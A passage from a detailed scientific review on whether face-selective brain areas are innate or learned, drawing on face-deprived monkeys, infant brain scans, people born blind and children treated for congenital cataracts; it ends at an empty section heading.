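Arcaro and colleagues tested whether the patches would appear in monkeys that had not seen faces. Staff in welders' masks raised three rhesus macaques by hand from birth. Isolation alone can harm a young monkey's development, so the staff played with the monkeys several times a day and gave them toys, soft towels and furry surrogate mothers that hung from the cage and moved. The monkeys could also hear and smell other monkeys, but a curtain kept them from seeing them. In regular assessments the three animals were lively and curious, and they later joined ordinary groups of juveniles without trouble. Four control monkeys grew up among other monkeys.

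The deprivation was nearly complete, but testing required some pictures of faces. The three monkeys saw none before 90 days of age. After that, they spent at most two hours a week in viewing sessions and scans, where faces were a small part of what they saw. Scans that included faces began at 151, 173 and 225 days.

In the scanner, the monkeys saw 20-second blocks of faces, hands or objects, matched for brightness and fineness of detail. The control monkeys had the usual face patches along the superior temporal sulcus. The deprived monkeys had weak or scattered face-selective responses that changed from scan to scan, or no reliable ones. To measure consistency, the researchers correlated each monkey's activity pattern in one session with its pattern in the others. They then repeated the calculation without the parts of the sulcus that responded more to objects than to faces, since these could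 make the patterns look alike even if no part responded more to faces.

| Measurement in the superior temporal sulcus | Control monkeys | Face-deprived monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between scans, faces against objects | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| The same, without object-selective parts | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Agreement between scans, hands against objects | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| The same, without object-selective parts | 0.26 | 0.65 |
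| Average number of hand-selective cubic millimetres | 202 | 311 |

The 0.02 is the most important figure. Outside the regions that preferred objects, the deprived monkeys had no consistent pattern of response to faces. Their brains did respond to faces on the screen, but less than to hands or objects.

Poor scans or inattention are unlikely to explain the difference. The primary visual cortex responded similarly in both groups, and the deprived monkeys showed strong hand areas in the same sessions that showed no face areas. Seven blocks of each kind of picture were enough to reveal the face patches in control monkeys, but 33 blocks revealed none in the deprived monkeys. The researchers knew which monkeys had been deprived, and the comparison was small, with three monkeys in one group and four in the other, but every deprived monkey differed from every control in the same direction.

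The rest of the visual system looked normal. The deprived monkeys had body and scene areas in the usual places, and their maps of the visual field matched the controls' maps about as closely as those matched one another. The hand areas were somewhat larger than usual but lay mostly in their normal location, deeper in the sulcus than most face patches, so hands had probably not taken over cortex that faces would have occupied. The damage was therefore specific to the category that the monkeys had not seen. This does not show that the hand, body and scene areas are learned, because the monkeys had seen all three, and an inborn hand area would look just as normal.

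The monkeys' gaze differed too. Arcaro and colleagues let them look freely at 266 pictures, 19 of which had both faces and hands prominently in view. In these 19 pictures, all four controls looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. In pictures with neither, such as a hammer or some clothes pegs, the groups looked at similar places. The researchers concluded that faces are not inherently interesting to a monkey and that control monkeys learn to look at them because faces come with rewards.

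That explanation fits the hands well, since gloved hands had fed the deprived monkeys and played with them. But these monkeys had also spent months among people whose heads were blank, so they may have learned to ignore heads, which is different from having no experience of them.

Arcaro and Livingstone report that the monkeys' face areas never became as strong as normal, even after about a year of controlled rearing had ended and the monkeys could see faces. Either the cortex can form strong face areas only during an early period, or the monkeys kept looking at other things even when they could look at faces. The second explanation is hard to rule out, because an animal that prefers to look at hands gets less practice with faces.

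### How a map could turn into a face patch

Livingstone's group offers the retinotopic proto-map as an explanation for why face patches appear in almost the same place in every monkey, even if nothing in the cortex is set aside for faces.

1. In each of the maps that a monkey is born with, some parts serve the centre of gaze and others serve the periphery.
2. Infants look at whatever their eyes pick up easily, at things that move, and increasingly at whatever brings food or comfort. For most infants that means faces.
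3. An animal looks at something by pointing the centre of its gaze at it. Images of faces therefore keep activating the central part of the map, while walls and landscapes fill the periphery.
4. Connections that are active together grow stronger and the others weaken. Neighbouring neurons are connected to one another, so those that respond to similar things end up in clusters.
5. The result is a patch of cortex that responds to faces, in the part of the map where faces usually fell.

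The bias toward curves at the centre of the map may come from "end-stopped" neurons, which respond to a short line but respond less and less as the line extends beyond a certain length. That length is short near the centre of gaze. A long straight edge runs into the inhibitory regions at the ends of the neuron's receptive field, while a curve bends away before reaching them. Arcaro and Livingstone report that infant macaques have the link between fine detail and curvature before they develop any face patches.

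The strengthening in the fourth step is often written as a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb:

Δw = η · x · y

where w is the strength of a connection, x the activity of the neuron sending the signal, y the activity of the neuron receiving it, and η the speed of learning. If each neuron can support only a limited total strength of connections, a gain for one input costs the others. Suppose that a neuron at first responds to anything round with marks on it, including faces and clocks. If the monkey sees faces for hours every day and a clock now and then, the connections that carry face features will crowd out the rest. The neuron's response to clocks will fall, and this is the kind of change that Livingstone's group saw when the response to objects declined.

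Several of their other observations fit the model. Control monkeys looked at faces more than at hands well before they had face patches, so looking could help to produce the patches. The maps were normal in the deprived monkeys, as expected if the maps come first. Scene areas lay in parts of the cortex that serve peripheral vision, and the two face patches on the lip of the sulcus lay in a strip that serves central vision. However, the two patches deeper in the sulcus lay in regions that serve vision further from the centre, where the model does not clearly predict face patches. Nobody has measured the rewards that supposedly teach a monkey to look at faces. This second step is the least well supported of the five, and an inborn bias toward faces could replace it without changing the other four.

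Monkeys trained on human symbols provide separate support, because they developed areas for the symbols in similar places from one animal to the next. Arcaro and Livingstone mention two parallels in humans. People who can read have a region for text that illiterate people lack, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have regions that respond to its characters. Together, experience and the existing layout of the cortex are evidently enough to produce a specialised area in a predictable place.

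The symbol areas form in consistent locations without a dedicated genetic plan, so the consistent location of a face area does not prove that it is inborn. Face areas may still develop differently, because a brain with a head start on faces could also learn symbols by general methods.

### The first 90 days

Arcaro and colleagues state that face looking "is not innate". Their results from face-deprived monkeys don't support such a broad claim, because they first showed the monkeys faces after 90 days. They had a good reason to wait, since earlier tests would have broken the deprivation. But human newborns' tendency to follow a face-like pattern seems to fade between four and six weeks of age, and macaques' vision matures faster than ours. A similar tendency in the monkeys could have faded before the first test.

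Infant monkeys' face preferences change in the early months. *Experience-dependent changes in the development of face preferences in infant rhesus monkeys* reports that infants preferred faces of their own species to those of other species from birth, but later reversed this preference. A test at three months is therefore a poor guide to what a newborn monkey would do.

According to *Face processing in animal models*, research on three-week-old rhesus monkeys raised without seeing faces supports the idea that monkeys have a coarse early representation of faces, which experience quickly tunes to their own species. Arcaro and colleagues did not study this early period. If the idea is right, their face-deprived monkeys may well have been interested in faces at three weeks and lost that interest by 13 weeks.

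Arcaro and colleagues considered the possibility that an inborn interest in faces needs experience to keep it going. They replied that such a predisposition would be weak and hard to distinguish from learning. That is certainly true in a three-month-old monkey, but in the first week the predictions differ, because a monkey with an inborn interest should turn toward a face it has had no chance to learn about, as chicks do. Even a short-lived predisposition could be important, since a few weeks of turning toward faces might be enough to start the learning.

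### Could an inborn face area have withered?

Deprivation can destroy what was there at birth as well as prevent something from forming. For example, if a young monkey's eye is kept closed, it loses cortical connections that it had at birth. Kobylkov and colleagues point out that several months without seeing faces could likewise have altered the monkeys' cortex, in which case exposure to faces maintains the face patches but does not create them.

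Arcaro and colleagues reply that the monkeys probably never had an inborn face area to lose. Nobody has reported a face area at birth or a genetic marker for one, which would be the best evidence that the area is inborn. The early "face" regions in one-month-old monkeys do not respond more strongly to faces than to objects. They add that the idea of an inborn category is "essentially unfalsifiable" if the category can leave no trace at birth and disappear without experience.

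The first part of this reply is convincing for face patches, because even monkeys that see faces all day have no stable patches until about 150 to 200 days. The deprived monkeys therefore cannot have lost such patches during their first few months. But they could have lost something that a scanner would miss. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that newborns might have scattered face-selective neurons that have not yet gathered into a patch. In chicks, only 8% of the sampled neurons were face-selective, compared with about 75% in the face patches of adult monkeys. An area with so few face-selective neurons would probably look unselective in a scan.

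Electrodes could test whether monkeys are born with a group of face-selective neurons, because such a group should be there before a monkey sees its first face. The scans of older monkeys cannot test this.

### A detector outside the cortex

Arcaro and colleagues scanned the cortex for face areas. Morton and Johnson had placed Conspec below the cortex, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara argue that an inborn detector there could exist despite the finding. They see the control monkeys' early interest in faces as evidence for it, since a separate, older mechanism might have made those monkeys look at faces before they had face patches.

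Livingstone's group had scanned normal monkeys for signs of a subcortical face detector. The pulvinar responded to faces, scrambled faces and objects alike at every age. The amygdala did not respond reliably to any of them, but neurons there do respond to faces in adults, so the method may not have been sensitive enough to detect a response. The scans don't support the idea that a subcortical detector trains the cortex, but they are only weak evidence against it.

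The deprived monkeys' behaviour is harder to reconcile with a subcortical detector. If the detector works throughout life, as Morton and Johnson's updated theory proposes, the monkeys should still have been drawn to faces at three months and later, but they looked at hands instead. A defender has to argue that the detector had faded, that it needs exposure to faces to keep working, or that hands attracted the monkeys more strongly. The last is plausible because the main measure compared faces with hands, the most rewarding objects in the monkeys' lives. A fairer test would have paired a face with something equally unfamiliar.

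### The dispute over Sugita's monkeys

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any faces. He reported that the monkeys then preferred photographs of human and monkey faces and could tell individuals of both species apart. For the next month, each monkey saw faces of only one species, human or monkey. Afterwards the monkeys were good at telling apart faces of the species they had seen, but had marked difficulty with faces of the other species.

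Defenders of inborn face perception often cite the first result, but Arcaro and colleagues reexamined the statistics in Sugita's paper and concluded that the experiment does not support an inborn bias. The result seems to contradict their own, since Sugita's monkeys had lived without faces for at least as long and still looked at them. The deprived monkeys had looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was statistically significant only in the control monkeys. The same was true of telling individuals apart.

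The correction is fair, but it does not make the experiment evidence for their own view. With so few animals, a real preference could easily fall short of significance, and a result that is significant in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. The two experiments also tested different preferences, since Sugita compared faces with objects and Arcaro and colleagues mainly compared faces with hands. A monkey could find faces slightly more interesting than most objects and much less interesting than the hands that feed it. Species may also matter, since Sugita's monkeys were Japanese macaques and the others were rhesus macaques.

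The evidence about what happened after the deprivation is stronger. One month of seeing faces was enough to change which faces Sugita's monkeys could tell apart, even in animals up to two years old. In the monkeys raised by masked staff, later exposure did not restore normal face patches. Perhaps telling individuals apart depends less on normal face patches than researchers usually assume, or perhaps Sugita's monkeys kept something the others lost. Nobody has scanned monkeys like Sugita's to find out.

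### Recordings that could settle the matter

The chick and monkey results can be reconciled if an animal is born with a rough face detector outside the cortex, much as Morton and Johnson proposed, but develops face patches only after seeing faces. Livingstone's group could accept most of this, since their model works only if something leads infants to look at faces.

The strong versions on each side cannot both be right. If newborn monkeys have neurons in the temporal cortex that prefer a face-like arrangement, the proto-map account is incomplete, because fine detail and curvature do not distinguish an upright face from an inverted one. If they have no such neurons anywhere in the brain and no interest in faces, then at least one primate lacks a counterpart to the chicks' detector, and the claim that the detector is 300 million years old becomes doubtful.

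Settling this would take recordings from single neurons in monkeys that have not yet seen a face. Brain scans would help little, because Livingstone's group could not get strong responses from the cortex before about four weeks. The electrodes would need to record from the superior colliculus, pulvinar and amygdala as well as the temporal cortex, since a face-selective response in the cortex might only be relaying a signal from those subcortical areas. Kobylkov and Vallortigara recommend showing both photographs and schematic patterns, including inverted and asymmetric ones. The test would also need a top-heavy pattern that does not look like a face. Keepers would have to wear masks for days or weeks instead of a year, which would reduce both the harm to the monkeys and the risk that any innate response to faces deteriorates before the test.

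Researchers could answer the question that the existing experiments leave open by recording from monkeys that have never seen a face, some in the first week of life and others at 90 days. If neurons that prefer faces were present in the first week but absent at 90 days, that would mean Arcaro and colleagues tested their monkeys too late to see what the animals were born with. If there were none at either age, that would be the best evidence yet that face detection is learned.

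## Face-related brain organisation in fetuses, infants and people born blind

Researchers cannot put electrodes into the brains of healthy babies, so the human evidence comes mostly from scans. In 2020, Emory University's *Earliest look at newborns' visual cortex* reported that a baby's brain "appears hardwired" for seeing faces as early as six days after birth. The babies were asleep in the scanner, and the researchers found that activity in certain regions rose and fell together, which is evidence about how those regions are connected. Scans of awake infants can also show that a region responds differently to broad categories, such as faces and scenes. But a region is face-selective only if it responds more to faces than to every other kind of picture. People often call all of these findings "hardwired", although a brain could have the connections, and even regions that respond differently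 to broad categories, without having any face-selective area.

### Connections soon after birth

Kamps, Hendrix and colleagues (2020), in *Connectivity at the origins of domain specificity*, provided the evidence behind Emory's announcement. They scanned 30 sleeping newborns with an average age of 27 days. Even during sleep, activity in every part of the brain drifts up and down. If aₜ and bₜ are the activity of two regions at moment t, and ā and b̄ are their averages, the strength of the link between them is the correlation

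r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √( Σ (aₜ − ā)² · Σ (bₜ − b̄)² )

which is 1 if the regions rise and fall in perfect step and 0 if they are unrelated.

Kamps and colleagues used a map of adult brains to mark where each baby's face and scene areas would later be. The face areas were the occipital face area (in the inferior occipital gyrus) and the fusiform face area (in the fusiform gyrus). In 27 of the 30 newborns, activity was more strongly correlated, on average, between two future face areas or two future scene areas than between a future face area and a future scene area.

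In one exception to this pattern, the future fusiform face area correlated about as strongly with a future scene area as with the occipital face area. This may be because the fusiform and scene areas are only about 14 mm apart in a newborn, and fMRI signals spread a little. The overall difference remained when the researchers looked only at correlations between opposite sides of the brain, which this spread cannot affect.

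The future face areas also tended to correlate with the part of the primary visual cortex that serves the centre of gaze, and the scene areas with the part that serves the periphery. This supports an inborn retinotopic proto-map, although the tendency was not reliable for the fusiform face area alone in newborns or adults. The links within each network remained after the researchers controlled for the influence of the primary visual cortex, so shared input from it does not fully explain them.

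None of this is a response to faces, since the babies were asleep and saw nothing. Connections can influence where the brain learns something without containing any of what it learns, as research on reading shows. Evolution cannot have prepared the brain for text, yet *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* argues that the future reading area has distinctive connections from birth. Other research has found that the pattern of connections in a child's brain before the child can read predicts where the reading area will appear.

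By 27 days, a baby has also had faces in view for about 60 hours, if the head-camera estimates hold for the first weeks, so younger babies are a better test of whether the connections are inborn. *Development of visual cortex in human neonates is selectively modified* includes 73 newborns scanned within a day of birth. Regions of their ventral cortex, the underside of the brain where the fusiform gyrus lies, correlated more with their counterparts on the opposite side (0.29 on average) than with adjacent regions (0.19) or distant ones (0.04). The cortex was therefore already divided into distinct regions, and most of that division must have formed in the womb, without experience of faces. These averages do not show whether the future face areas already had special links with each other.

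### Faces against scenes, and faces against objects

To find out what these regions respond to, researchers have to scan infants who are awake, which is much harder. For *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* (2017), Deen, Richardson and colleagues scanned 17 infants and got usable data from nine, aged three to eight months. The infants watched short films of faces and natural scenes. In eight of the nine, some regions responded more to faces and others more to scenes, and these regions were in much the same places as in adults.

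However, faces and scenes differ in many ways, and a region that responded to any compact object in the middle of the screen would also respond more to faces than to scenes. Six of the infants had also watched films of objects and bodies, and none of their regions responded reliably more to faces than to objects. The infants' brains therefore showed a broad division between categories, but no detectable face-selective area.

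Deen and colleagues doubted that poor data explained the missing preference, because the same scans clearly showed regions that responded more to objects than to faces. Better equipment later changed the result. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway*, showed infants some of the same films. They used a new head coil (the part of the scanner that picks up the signal) and a scanning method with finer resolution. They recruited 87 infants aged two to nine months, and 19 of those scanned with the new coil had enough data for the main test.

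That test risked being circular, because researchers who search a noisy scan for the spots that respond most to faces will always find some. Kosakowski and colleagues therefore divided each infant's data. They used one part to select voxels (the small blocks that make up a scan) from the area where adults have the fusiform face area, taking the 5% that responded most strongly to faces compared with objects. They then measured those voxels' responses to every category in the rest of the data. The voxels responded more to faces than to bodies, objects or scenes, and the result held when the researchers selected as many as 30% of the voxels, or about 218 cubic millimetres.

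The researchers repeated the analysis on other infants they had scanned with the older coil and method. These infants showed no reliable selectivity, and the difference between the two sets of scans was reliable. The earlier failure to find a face-selective area is therefore better explained by the scanning method than by infants' brains. Measurement problems might also partly explain why face patches were missing in scans of very young monkeys.

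### How early the selectivity appears

*Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) combined the team's two sets of scans to compare younger and older infants. The team had enough data for 37 scanning sessions with 33 infants, which they divided into a younger half, aged about two to five months, and an older half. They also examined the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that responds to social information in adults. The table shows how much more each region responded to faces than to objects, in the scanner's arbitrary units.

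| Region | Younger half | Older half | Faces reliably above bodies, objects and scenes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area | 0.66 | 0.77 | Both halves |
| Superior temporal sulcus | 0.93 | 1.43 | Both halves |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | 0.68 | 1.95 | Older half; younger half in one of two analyses |
| Occipital face area | 0.24 | 1.11 | Older half only |
| Early visual cortex | 0.45 | 1.21 | Neither half |

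A stronger response to faces than to objects is not enough to show that a brain region is selective for faces. In the older infants, early visual cortex also responded more to faces than to objects (last row), so the films must have differed in brightness, detail or some other simple property. The fusiform face area also responded more to faces than to bodies or scenes, but early visual cortex did not.

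Researchers have usually assumed that the occipital face area sends input to the fusiform face area, so if visual areas mature in sequence, it is surprising that the fusiform area becomes selective for faces first. However, the occipital face area is small and hard to find even in adults, and Kosakowski and colleagues caution that their scans of the youngest infants do not show that it was absent.

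Margaret Livingstone accepted the 2022 results but not the conclusion. She told Scientific American's *Infants as Young as Two Months May Be Able to Detect Faces* that the infants' brains were probably responding to curved shapes with fine detail at the centre of the visual field. Kosakowski's team had tried to rule out a similar explanation by measuring the curvature and coarse detail in the films. They found the most in the films of objects and in the abstract swirls used as a baseline, but the fusiform face area responded more to faces than to either.

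This rules out a preference for curves or coarse detail in general, but perhaps not Livingstone's more specific suggestion. The films showed a child's face alone on a black background, so the infants were likely to look at fine, curved detail. Upside-down or scrambled faces would have been a better test, because they keep most of that detail but disrupt the arrangement of a face.

Scalp recordings suggest a later date. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, a 2024 EEG study, reports that distinct responses to the category of faces emerge only after about four months. Scalp electrodes pick up activity on the underside of the brain only weakly, so both results could be right. The stronger EEG response to upright face-like patterns in the first days of life comes from a simpler comparison, between three blobs and the same blobs upside down.

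Even the earliest of these dates leaves time for learning. Kosakowski and colleagues point out that a five-month-old has had hundreds of hours of visual experience. Their results rule out the idea that face areas need years to form. On the proto-map account, they must form within a few months. Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, agreed in *Scientific American* that experience must play some role.

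### Twelve categories at two months

*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on visual categories that left out human faces. The team scanned 130 infants at about two months and half of them again at about nine months, and got usable data from 101 and 44 infants respectively. The infants saw pictures of cats, crabs, birds, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishware, fences, food, supermarket shelves, shopping carts, towels and trees. The team omitted faces because others had already found selective responses to them in infants, and because people probably have specialised mechanisms for them. The results are therefore about how the young visual cortex sorts things in general.

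The researchers looked at patterns of activity across many voxels, using a method called representational similarity analysis.

1. They recorded the pattern of activity that each of the 36 pictures (three per category) produced in a region.
2. They measured how similar the patterns were for every pair of pictures. Thirty-six pictures make 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 different pairs.
3. They did the same for adults, and for the activity of artificial networks shown the same pictures.
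4. They checked whether pairs that were similar in infants were also similar in adults or in a network, by correlating the rankings of the pairs.

If a brain's activity patterns for two cats are more alike than its patterns for a cat and a tree, the brain is separating the categories in some way, whether or not the infant knows what a cat is. These similarities can also be compared between a brain and an artificial neural network, even though the two share no common units such as voxels.

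Patterns in the ventral visual cortex of two-month-olds already distinguished the categories, even after the researchers allowed for colour, size, elongation and compactness. The correlation with adults was 0.58 at two months and 0.65 at nine months. The distinction between animate and inanimate things was weak at two months (a correlation of 0.20) and stronger at nine months (0.55) and in adults (0.66).

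These figures describe the group better than any single infant. The average correlations between different infants' patterns in this region were all below 0.01 at two months, and the researchers found reliable structure only by averaging over thousands of pairs of scans. In the lateral object areas, on the side of the brain, they found no consistent structure at two months. The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* quotes O'Doherty as saying that individual infants might still have structure there that differs from one infant to the next.

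The team compared infants' brains with three versions of AlexNet, an artificial neural network: one with random weights, one trained on labelled pictures, and one trained without labels by comparing pictures with one another. Both trained versions matched infants' brains better than the random one. The ventral visual cortex best matched the later layers, which respond to complex features.

The comparison shows that the features in an infant's brain resemble features that a network can learn from pictures. It cannot show that the infants learned their categories too, because evolution might have built similar features into the brain, just as the retina is wired to pick out edges without any learning. O'Doherty and colleagues suspect that something is inborn, because two-month-olds see so little detail and colour.

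However, a two-month-old has been awake for several hundred hours. An infant would not need to have seen a crab or a supermarket shelf to separate them, because features learned from other things might be enough. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether infants learn the structure quickly or have it from birth, and scans soon after birth would be needed to decide between these possibilities. Their results make either one more plausible than slow learning over the first year, but do not show that a two-month-old can tell a face from other things.

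### Touch and sound in people born blind

People born blind have never seen a face, so they provide a test that infants cannot. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) had blind people feel models of faces and other objects while in a scanner. According to Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain*, 15 people blind from birth and 15 sighted people explored the 3D-printed models on a rotating turntable. Touching the face models produced face-selective responses in the blind participants' lateral fusiform gyrus, in much the same place as in sighted people.

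Sound gives a similar result. In 2017 van den Hurk and colleagues played blind people sounds associated with faces, such as whistling, and sounds associated with bodies, objects and scenes. The categories produced different patterns in the ventral cortex, and the patterns from blind people could be used to predict which category a sighted person was looking at.

Two other teams used devices that turn images into sound. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, trained adults born blind to recognise faces this way, and found that the fusiform gyrus then responded more strongly to those faces than to other shapes. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, found a similar response in people who had learned to distinguish schematic faces from houses and other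 shapes. Since both groups were trained as adults, these results are better evidence of what the region can learn than of what it was like at birth.

The touch experiment is a problem for the proto-map account, because people born blind have never repeatedly seen faces at the centre of their gaze. Ratan Murty and colleagues suggest that long-range connections to other parts of the brain determine the face area's location instead. Nancy Kanwisher, the team's senior member, argues in Medical Xpress' *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind* (2020) that these connections are present at birth. She also told MIT News that visual input probably still plays a role in sighted people.

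The results show that the fusiform face area can develop without help from a visual template such as Conspec, which would have nothing to respond to in a blind person. Such a template could still help a sighted infant find faces. The results do not show that face areas develop without any experience of faces. A blind adult has spent decades hearing people talk and has felt at least one face, their own. They could have learned what a face is like through touch, with connections determining where in the brain that knowledge would go.

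Infants also may not have the same brain connections as adults. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared blind and sighted adults with 475 infants. In adults, some parts of the visual cortex have stronger links with the frontal areas for language or mathematics, especially in blind people, but the infants had no such specialised links. This shows that some specialised connections in a blind adult's brain develop after birth, though the connections that matter for faces may be different.

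The findings in blind people seem to contradict those in monkeys raised without seeing faces, which did not develop normal face patches. One possible explanation is that different inputs compete for the brain region that usually responds to faces. The monkeys could see, so that region had years of other images to respond to, including the hands that fed them. In blind people it has no images to respond to, so it may respond to touch and hearing instead. Nobody has tested whether the monkeys' brains would have responded to faces by touch, and humans and monkeys may also differ.

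### Social interest as a possible starting point

In *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (2018), Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe argued that face areas form in parts of the visual cortex that have special links with the medial prefrontal cortex, which becomes active when someone responds to the infant. Faces are usually present at such moments, so signals from the prefrontal cortex would lead the connected visual areas to specialise in faces. On this view, infants are born with an interest in people but learn what a face looks like from experience.

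The proposal would explain why face areas form in the same place in blind people, since they too interact with others. Powell and colleagues also argued that the proto-map could not explain why newborns look at faces, or why infants' brains already distinguish faces from scenes.

Livingstone, Arcaro and Schade replied in *Cortex Is Cortex* that the proto-map does explain why infants' brains respond more strongly to faces than to scenes. Its preference for curves at the centre of gaze would produce this difference even without a preference for faces over objects, which no study had yet found in infants. The 2022 scans did find that preference, which weakened the reply.

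They conceded that their model does not explain why newborns look at faces, and that subcortical processes may guide the first looks. They still rejected a face template, partly because the contrast between the eyes and the rest of the face varies between ethnic groups and between primate species, which makes a fixed template for dark eyes on light skin less plausible. But this argument is weak against a template that specifies only three blobs in the right arrangement.

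They answered that the experiment with sounds shows how much the brain can change after birth, and that general connections between maps might carry the signals without any social meaning. They also pointed out that in monkeys, face patches are less strongly connected to the medial prefrontal cortex than the surrounding cortex is. This is the most direct evidence against the social proposal, although it comes from adult monkeys and human connections may differ. Social experience still matters indirectly in their model, because it rewards infants for looking at faces.

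Later findings give the social proposal some support. The medial prefrontal cortex seems to respond selectively to faces at about the same age as the fusiform face area, as the proposal would require, though this does not show which region influences the other. *Face Selectivity in Social (But Not Perceptual) Areas of the Infant Brain*, an early analysis reported by Saxe's group in 2020, suggested that the social areas became selective for faces first. That order largely disappeared once the team had better scans.

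*Functional Connectivity in the Social Perception Pathway at Birth* reports that newborns' connections within a pathway for social perception, on the right side of the brain, predicted how much attention they paid to faces at four months. Connections in the ventral pathway, which includes the fusiform face area, did not predict this. An early interest in people may depend on different parts of the brain from those that later recognise faces. However, the correlation does not show that the social perception connections caused the interest. Those connections also grew stronger with age, perhaps because of the babies' social experience.

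Both accounts can explain the results from monkeys raised by masked keepers, so these results do not settle the dispute either. In these monkeys, the usual face region came to respond preferentially to hands. This happened because the keepers used their hands to feed and play with the monkeys, according to the social account, or because the monkeys spent so much time looking at hands, according to Livingstone.

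Separating the two explanations would require an infant who sees faces but never interacts with the people they belong to. Normal development provides a similar separation for scenes, because babies see rooms and landscapes for months before they can move around in them. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) found that scene areas are already selective at that stage, so they do not need practice at navigating to become selective. Normal development provides no such separation for faces, because most of the faces a young infant sees belong to people who also feed it, hold it and talk to it.

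## Children who first see after cataract surgery

Some babies are born with the lenses of both eyes so clouded by cataracts that their retinas receive light but no patterns. Surgery lets them see shapes for the first time. In rich countries they usually have it within months of birth, but elsewhere some wait ten years or more. These late-sighted children are the closest human equivalent of the monkeys raised by masked keepers, because they too start life without seeing a face.

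Unlike the monkeys, which saw everything except faces, the children saw no patterns at all before surgery, so any trouble they have with faces may be part of a wider trouble with seeing. They had also already listened to people and touched their faces. Even after surgery, the children need contact lenses or artificial lenses, many have involuntary eye movements (nystagmus), and their acuity usually stays below normal.

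### The first hour of focused sight

Sighted infants stop preferring an upright face-like pattern to an inverted one at about five or six weeks. Mondloch, Lewis and colleagues (2013), in *Infant face preferences after binocular visual deprivation*, tested whether this change depends on age or visual experience. They studied seven infants who had surgery for dense cataracts and received contact lenses one or two weeks later, at 5 to 25 weeks of age. The lenses gave the infants their first focused view, and the researchers tested them within an hour.

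A tester held up cards 33 cm from the infant's eyes, with a different pattern on each side, and watched the infant through a small hole in the middle. The tester did not know what the patterns were and judged which side the infant preferred. One card had three squares arranged like a face on one side and the same arrangement upside down on the other. Four of the seven infants preferred the upright arrangement, one preferred the inverted one, and two had no preference. None of seven sighted infants of the same ages preferred the upright arrangement, but 9 of 12 newborns in an earlier experiment had.

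Another card paired a schematic face with its photographic negative. Sighted infants begin to prefer the normal version between 6 and 12 weeks. All the sighted infants matched to the four oldest patients preferred it, but none of those four patients did.

Mondloch and colleagues concluded that face preferences change after birth because of visual experience. The negative-contrast result supports this well. The evidence from the three squares is weaker, since a difference as large as four of seven infants against none of seven would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The follow-up adds little to that evidence, because the three infants retested after three to six weeks of sight had not preferred the upright squares on the first day and still did not. It was more informative about the schematic face, because both infants tested 11 weeks after treatment had come to prefer the normal version.

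The patients may also have seen blurred faces before the test. Between surgery and getting their lenses, their eyes were out of focus by roughly 20 to 30 dioptres. An eye that is out of focus spreads a point of light over an angle, in radians, of about the pupil's width in metres times the error in dioptres. For a 3 mm pupil and an error of 30 dioptres, the angle is 0.09 radians, or about 5 degrees. The eyes of a person 30 cm away are about 12 degrees apart, so the patients might have seen them as two dark smudges. Still, the sighted infants had seen far more of faces and did not prefer the upright squares, so learning is a poor explanation for the patients' preference.

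If the preference is real, it can last a long time without patterned vision, because one of the four infants who showed it did not see clearly until 25 weeks. But the upright pattern was also top-heavy, as in most experiments on newborns, so the infants could have kept a general bias toward top-heavy patterns and not a face template.

If any kind of visual experience makes the early bias fade, the monkeys that first saw faces after 90 days could have lost theirs by looking at toys and hands, even though infants with cataracts kept theirs longer.

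Acuity recovers much faster than face preferences develop. Maurer (2017) reports in *Critical periods re-examined* that infants treated in their first nine months have a newborn's acuity when they first see. Their acuity then improves as much in an hour of seeing as it normally would in six weeks, and almost all of these infants are within the normal range by their first birthday. In the few infants who were retested, face preferences took the usual number of weeks to change.

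### The spacing of facial features

The lasting effects appear years later. In *Early visual experience and face processing* (2001), Le Grand, Mondloch, Maurer and Brent tested 14 patients aged 9 to 21. The patients had gone without patterned vision for the first 62 to 187 days of life (118 on average) and had been able to see for at least nine years since. On each trial, a face appeared for a fifth of a second, then another face appeared, and the patient judged whether the two were the same. The faces in one set differed only in the shape of the eyes and mouth, and those in the other set differed only in where the eyes and mouth were placed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

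| What differed | Patients, upright | Controls, upright | Patients, upside down | Controls, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of features | 80 | 79 | 78 | 80 |
| Spacing of features | 62 | 81 | 55 | 59 |

The patients were normal at judging features, but they judged spacing in upright faces about as poorly as other people judge it in upside-down ones. Their scores were unrelated to how long they had gone without patterned vision, although 14 patients are too few to rule out a modest effect. If the brain needs visual input during a particular period to develop this skill, two months without patterned vision was apparently enough to miss the important part of that period.

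*Global processing in amblyopia* describes patients who were as sensitive as other people to spacing in houses and in monkey faces. Geldart, Mondloch and colleagues (2002), in *The effect of early visual deprivation on the development of face processing*, found that patients had trouble matching a person's face when the angle of the head changed, but could match expressions, tell where someone was looking and read lips. Adult patients are also worse than other adults at remembering famous faces.

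When the top half of one face is placed on the bottom half of another, most people find it hard to judge the top half alone, because the two halves fuse into what looks like a new person. Maurer reports that patients do better than controls at this task. Their advantage reflects a deficit, since it suggests that they take in a face piece by piece instead of as a whole. Mondloch and colleagues mention signs that their face processing may become more normal in adulthood.

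### Detection after early treatment

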